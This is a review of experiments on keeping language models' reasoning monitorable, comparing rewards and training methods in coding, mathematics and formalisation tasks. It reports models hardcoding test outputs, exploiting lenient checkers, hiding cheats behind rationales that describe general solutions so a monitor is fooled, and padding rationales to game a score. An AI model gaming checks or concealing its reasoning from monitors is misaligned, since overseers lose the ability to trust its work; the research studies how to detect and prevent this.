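Anwar and colleagues tested the reward in three settings, each with a way to cheat:

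- In coding, the model saw two tests for a short Python task and earned the task reward by passing them. A third, hidden test exposed programs that had simply stored the expected outputs.
- In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the model's instructions hinted at this.
- In formalisation, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earned the task reward if the translation compiled, even if it stated something trivial.

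The models and the monitor each had 7 billion parameters, and the monitor read both the prompt and the rationale. One version of the training used only the task reward. A second added a reward for rationales that the monitor judged honest, and a third also rewarded the resampling score. This score compares an answer's probability after its own rationale with its average probability over 16 rationales. The score's reward was capped to keep it from outweighing the others. For comparison, some runs rewarded only genuine success.

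The table shows the results at the end of training. The last column, calculated from the cheating rate, is the accuracy of a monitor that never suspects cheating.

| Setting and rewards | Score (nats per token) | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Never suspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding: task, monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Coding: task, monitor, score | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
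| Coding: genuine success | 0.015 | 7.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Mathematics: task | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics: task, monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics: task, monitor, score | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Mathematics: genuine success | −0.011 | 2.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Formalisation: task | 0.019 | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Formalisation: task, monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
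| Formalisation: task, monitor, score | 0.059 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |
| Formalisation: genuine success | 0.019 | 7.2% | 78.7% | 92.8% |

Training on the task reward alone lowered both the score and the monitor's accuracy in mathematics and formalisation. That reward did not depend on what the rationales contained, so models can learn to write misleading rationales without any pressure to fool a monitor. In some runs, the model worked through a problem sensibly and then gave an answer that exploited the checker.

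In coding, by contrast, the monitor was right 92.5% of the time, although the score was almost zero. In one example, the model openly wrote that it could hardcode the results for the two cases. If a model always cheats and always admits it, its rationales are easy to monitor, but they barely distinguish one run from another, so the score is low.

Adding the monitor's reward made matters worse. The coding model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to describe a general solution while storing the test outputs. By the end, the monitor was about as accurate as one that never flags cheating.

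Rewarding the score as well reduced cheating to 11.9% in coding and raised genuine success from 25.4% to 71.2%. The combination probably works because a model that admits cheating loses the monitor's reward, while one that hides it in its rationale tends to get a lower score. An honest solution with an honest explanation does well on both. In mathematics, cheating almost disappeared. In formalisation, it fell to about a quarter of answers, and the monitor was right only about half of the time. Formalisation results were similar with another model, Gemma-4-12B.

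The drop in cheating is the clearest benefit. The monitor's high accuracy is weaker evidence, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate in coding and more accurate in the other two settings. A language model's ratings of how fully the rationales covered the reasoning behind the answer, from 0 to 4, are better evidence that the rationales improved. Adding the score raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 in coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 in formalisation, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in mathematics.

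Mutual information is never negative, so the negative scores in mathematics cannot be estimates of it. When the evaluator scores answers with the same probabilities that produced them, the expected score cannot be negative, even after division by length. The negative scores may come from a mismatch in temperature between sampling and scoring, since the model sampled its answers at 1.2.

### When the score and the monitor part ways

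In coding and mathematics, the score moved with the monitor's accuracy when the score was not itself a reward. Anwar and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two in windows of about 500 training steps. With only the task and monitor rewards, the correlation averaged 0.84 in coding and 0.48 in mathematics. When they also rewarded the score, the averages fell to 0.19 and −0.12. In formalisation, the correlation was close to zero in both cases.

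They interpret the fall in correlation as a sign that the reward kept rationales informative despite the monitor. That is plausible, because if both quantities stay high throughout training, only small fluctuations are left to correlate, and these may be mostly noise. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the score has lost its meaning. The high correlation isn't strong evidence that the score was valid either, since any two quantities that fall together during training will be correlated.

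In coding, the run with the score reward ended with twice the score of the run that rewarded genuine success, but its monitor was slightly less accurate and the model cheated more. In formalisation, two runs ended with the same score of 0.019, but monitor accuracy was 16% in one and 79% in the other. The run with the highest score had a monitor accuracy of only 51%. A developer who picked the model with the highest score would have made the wrong choice in both settings.

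Stronger rewards could also do damage. When Anwar and colleagues raised the reward cap for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, its rationales became very simple, many of its outputs were not even cheating programs, and the monitor's accuracy fell. The score still rewarded this behaviour. Careful tuning avoided most of the harm, but it requires an independent measure of success, such as the hidden test.

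A model can also raise the score by writing its whole answer in the rationale, which makes the answer very easy to predict. In formalisation, 53% of rationales contained the complete final answer after training with the score, compared with none after training for genuine success. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the model was using the rationale to draft, since it sometimes revised what it had written. When they deleted the copied text, the monitor's accuracy barely changed, from 51.2% to 51.6%, so the monitor was not relying on the copies. The copies may still account for much of the rise in the score, which the researchers did not recalculate after the deletion.

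### Telling the model about the reward

A model told how the score works might exploit it more. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions with three versions of the prompt. The first was ordinary, the second explained that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and the third described the estimator in detail and explained how to exploit it. A language model judged whether each rationale showed a deliberate attempt to game the reward.

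| Reward and prompt | Score | At least two copies of the answer | Judged deliberate | Coverage (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ordinary prompt | 0.0509 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.81 |
| Score, told what it rewards | 0.0642 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 3.52 |
| Score, told how to exploit it | 0.0578 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 3.81 |
| Task, ordinary prompt | 0.0389 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.82 |
| Task, told how to exploit the score | 0.0414 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.85 |

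The share of rationales with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The score rose by 26%, while the rating for coverage fell. Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the average score. Their judge found very few deliberate attempts, such as a rationale that included "That yields high MI" after matching its answer, but a model can learn to repeat its answer without mentioning the reward.

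The prompt alone does not explain the copying. Instructions for exploiting the score raised the share with two copies from 3.8% to 26.0% under the score reward, but only from 0.6% to 2.0% under the task reward. It is less clear that copying caused the higher scores, since repeating an answer does not raise the score when the other rationales lead to the same answer. The models' outputs also did not become noticeably more varied, which would have been another way to raise the score. Recalculating the score without the extra copies would show how much of the increase they produced.

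### Limiting private codes

A model can also earn a high score with rationales that the monitor cannot read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to discourage this by limiting how far training may change the answers that follow a given rationale. This makes it harder for the model to turn a sentence that used to lead to an honest program into a secret signal for cheating. The limit doesn't restrict which rationales the model writes. The researchers also concentrate the reward on the least informative rationales, so the model gains little from improving those that already score well.

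They started with a coding model that had learned to cheat without the monitor noticing, and trained it further without a task reward or any feedback from the monitor. They report how many cheats the monitor caught and how often it raised a false alarm, rather than its accuracy, which can be misleading when cheating is rare.

| Further training | Cheating | Genuine success | Cheats caught | False alarms |
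|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer rationales | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Score without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Score with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

This is better evidence that rewarding the score can help a monitor. Longer rationales alone had little effect on how many cheats it caught. Without the limit, the monitor caught more cheats but also wrongly flagged many programs as cheats, and fewer programs worked. Even with the limit, it missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

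*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes revelation, in which a model behaves as before but discloses what it is doing, from replacement, in which its reasoning and behaviour both change. Most of the gain in working programs came from replacement. When the researchers exchanged rationales between the original and retrained models, the retrained model's rationales led even the original model to write correct programs. The monitor also caught a larger share of the remaining cheats, which fits revelation.

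Training can also help a monitor without increasing the rationale's influence on the answer. On three sets of harmful requests, the same training made it easier to predict from a partial rationale whether the answer would be safe, but tests that cut the rationale short found no increase in its causal influence. The improvement may have come from greater consistency, because fewer partial rationales contained a plan to comply with a request that the model then refused. A developer who needs faithful rationales, not just predictable answers, would still have to test the rationales by intervention.

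Rewarding the result of an intervention directly also has problems. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. Correct decisions earned a 30% bonus if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The bonus improved neither faithfulness nor the decisions' dependence on the reasoning, which it targeted. Decision quality differed no more with and without the bonus than between repeated runs. A model could also earn such a bonus if its decisions depended on the reasoning being complete, regardless of what the reasoning said.

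### Routing learning through the rationale

Jia and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change how the model learns from them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a shortcut from prompt to answer earns the same reward as careful reasoning, so training strengthens both. Their four changes are meant to weaken what the model learns from the shortcut:

| Method | What it changes during learning | Effect on cheating in code repair |
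|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot attend to the prompt | Often visible in the rationale |
| Gradient mask | The answer attends to the prompt, but the learning signal cannot pass along that route | Almost never visible |
| CoT gradient | Only the computation at the rationale's tokens adjusts the model's weights | Visible most consistently |
| FACT | The prompt's hidden states receive a small disturbance, chosen to do the most harm, so the model cannot rely on them too closely | Often visible in the rationale |

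All four apply only during training. The trained model can still read the whole prompt when it answers a question, so none of them makes a shortcut impossible.

The arithmetic experiment gave a 1-billion-parameter model problems with a hint saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its rationales did not reliably contain the guessed number. All four changes made the number appear in the rationales much more often. With the CoT gradient, the model also solved substantially more of the problems that came with a wrong guess.

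The appearance of the number is weak evidence of disclosure. A rationale that solves the problem correctly will contain the number whenever the professor is right, and a rationale that silently adopts a wrong guess may contain it as its conclusion. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the rationale, and measured how far each change moved the answer in KL divergence. They compared the two effects with

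(rationale effect − prompt effect) / (rationale effect + prompt effect).

The measure subtracts the prompt's effect on the answer from the rationale's, so if changing the rationale moves the answer by 0.9 nats and changing the prompt moves it by 0.1, the result is 0.8. Ordinary training pushed the measure further and further below zero, meaning the prompt had more influence than the rationale. The measure stayed near or above zero with the two masks and the CoT gradient, and improved less consistently with FACT. Because this test changes both the rationale and the prompt, it gives stronger evidence than the mentions do that the methods moved influence into the rationale.

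### Visible shortcuts and removed ones

In code repair, the model had to fix a faulty program and earned its reward by passing visible tests. It could cheat by writing a lookup table, which stores the expected output for each test. Under every method, the model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became common. With the three successful methods, the model still cheated, but its rationales revealed it. In the example Jia and colleagues print, ordinary training produced a rationale about general bugs, while the other three rationales contained the lookup table. The pattern was the same when a separate language model checked whether the rationales revealed the cheating, and when the experiment was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter model.

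The dependence scores improved along with this disclosure. These scores were not part of any reward, so training did not directly push the model to inflate them, unlike in the experiments that rewarded the resampling score. The improvement may still be partly mechanical, because copying a lookup table into the rationale makes the answer easier to predict, and the added length alone can raise the rationale's share of the gradient.

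The mathematics experiment tested whether the benefit carried over to a shortcut that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The CoT gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints, but the model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. During ordinary training, the rationales for answers that followed the hint reflected it less and less. With the CoT gradient, about 90% of those rationales reflected the hint at least implicitly by the end, and the share that acknowledged it explicitly stayed stable.

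This model makes the same mistakes as the ordinary one, so it is no better for a user who needs the right answer, but it is much better for an auditor because the cause of a mistake is more likely to be in the text. The auditor can reject a program that contains a lookup table, or the developer can add tests that such a program would fail. Using the auditor's verdict as a training reward is riskier, since a similar reward in Anwar and colleagues' experiments led the coding model to hide its lookup tables behind descriptions of a general solution.
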